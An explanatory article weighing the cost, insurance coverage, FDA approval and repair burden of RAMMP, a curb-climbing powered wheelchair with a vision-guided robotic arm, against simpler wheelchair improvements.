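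An assistive arm could pay for itself by reducing the need for care. Petrich and colleagues cite a four-year study in care homes, in which users of an arm needed 2.8 hours of nursing help a day instead of 3.7. They call this a 40% reduction, but it is 24%. They also put the saving at about $20,000 a year. Users needed 0.9 fewer hours a day, or 329 fewer a year, so nursing would have to cost about $61 an hour to save that much. If the reduction were 40%, nursing would have to cost about $37 an hour.

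The error greatly changes how long an arm would take to pay for itself. If it saves $20,000 a year, that would take 12 to 21 months. If it reduces care by 0.9 hours a day and care costs $30 an hour, it saves just under $10,000 a year and would take two to three and a half years. Neither calculation includes fitting, training or repairs.

Half of the arm users in the care-home study were able to move out of assisted living, and a quarter found jobs. These gains would be far more valuable than an hour less nursing a day, but Petrich and colleagues mention no comparison group, so some of these people might have moved or found work anyway. The arms in everyday use at the time of their paper still had basic joystick controls, so the gains probably came without object recognition. RAMMP would have to show how much its vision system adds to them.

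### Who would pay

Few disabled people could buy such an arm themselves. Mudrick and colleagues surveyed 307 users of wheelchairs and scooters in 2023, and 62% of those who gave their income had $50,000 a year or less. For someone earning $50,000, an arm would cost 40% to 70% of a year's pre-tax income.

Insurance covers wheelchairs, but often with restrictions. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people and some younger disabled people, pays for equipment that is appropriate for use in the home. Since 2005, its test has been whether a person needs a wheelchair for daily activities at home, such as getting to the toilet or to a meal. Medicare deliberately excluded shopping and errands from this test. Many private insurers follow similar rules.

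RAMMP's chair fits these rules badly. Its curb-climbing base is useful almost entirely outside the home. The arm is easier to justify because people eat and drink at home, but the wheelchair rule concerns activities that a person can't do because of limited mobility. An insurer could argue that someone who can reach the table but can't lift the cup is limited by something other than mobility.

Insurers already refuse to cover much simpler equipment. In the survey, 43.3% of respondents had received a refusal in the previous five years. About 60% of the refusals were for a component, such as a seat elevator, a particular cushion or a better motor. Most people didn't appeal, although those who did won about half the time. The respondents came through disability organisations and online networks, so people with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer.

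The Department of Veterans Affairs also pays for wheelchairs through its health system. Only one respondent had used veterans' insurance, so the survey can't show whether veterans find it easier to get advanced equipment.

The chair also has to meet the requirements of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates powered wheelchairs as class II, or moderate-risk, devices. A company normally has to show that a new chair is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. If the FDA decided that nothing on the market was similar to a curb-climbing chair with a feeding arm, the developers would have to use a separate route for new kinds of device. Later changes, such as replacing DINOv2 with DINOv3, might require a new application if they could significantly affect safety, unless the FDA had approved a plan for them in advance. FDA permission to sell the chair would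 not oblige Medicare to pay for it.

### The case for simpler improvements

Some wheelchair users would rather have an ordinary chair that works well. In the comments on New Mobility's report on the award, Arthur Torrey asked for spare parts and repair information, and complained that chairs sold in the United States are worse than those available elsewhere. Andy Fink wanted a way to clean the wheels after driving through mud or snow. Others complained that the pin that locks a chair into a van catches on low thresholds. These are individual opinions, but the figures on part failures and refused components suggest that problems with repairs and basic equipment are widespread.

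A more complicated chair could make repairs harder. Suppose an ordinary chair has a 45% chance of a part failure in six months, the low end of the range in the studies. If the arm, cameras and computer add an independent 20% chance, the chance of at least one failure rises to 56%. A camera failure matters less than a wheel failure if the user can still drive the chair by hand. Rough ground may also cause breakdowns. *A Longitudinal Analysis of the Effects of Power Wheelchair Usage* describes a study of 11 people that looked for a link between road shocks and breakdowns, which would also matter for a chair designed to climb curbs.

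Cooper announced his plan to redesign the whole chair before these readers commented. The redesign gives the team a chance to lower the seat, improve the suspension and make parts easy to replace, though fitting six wheels and their motors under the seat could make lowering it harder. The open operating system more directly addresses the readers who wanted controls they could program themselves.

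The two aims also serve partly different people. Two readers found it hard to pick things up from the floor because powered chairs sit too high. A lower seat might solve that problem for someone with good use of their hands, at much less cost than a robotic arm, but it wouldn't help someone who can't grip the object.

Cancelling RAMMP would not pay for many simpler improvements. In the survey by Mudrick and colleagues, most people who paid part of the cost themselves spent less than $5,000. The project's full $41.5 million would cover one $5,000 bill each for 8,300 people, in a country with millions of wheelchair users. A change in Medicare's in-home rule would reach far more people, and RAMMP's chair would probably need the same change before many of its intended users could afford it.
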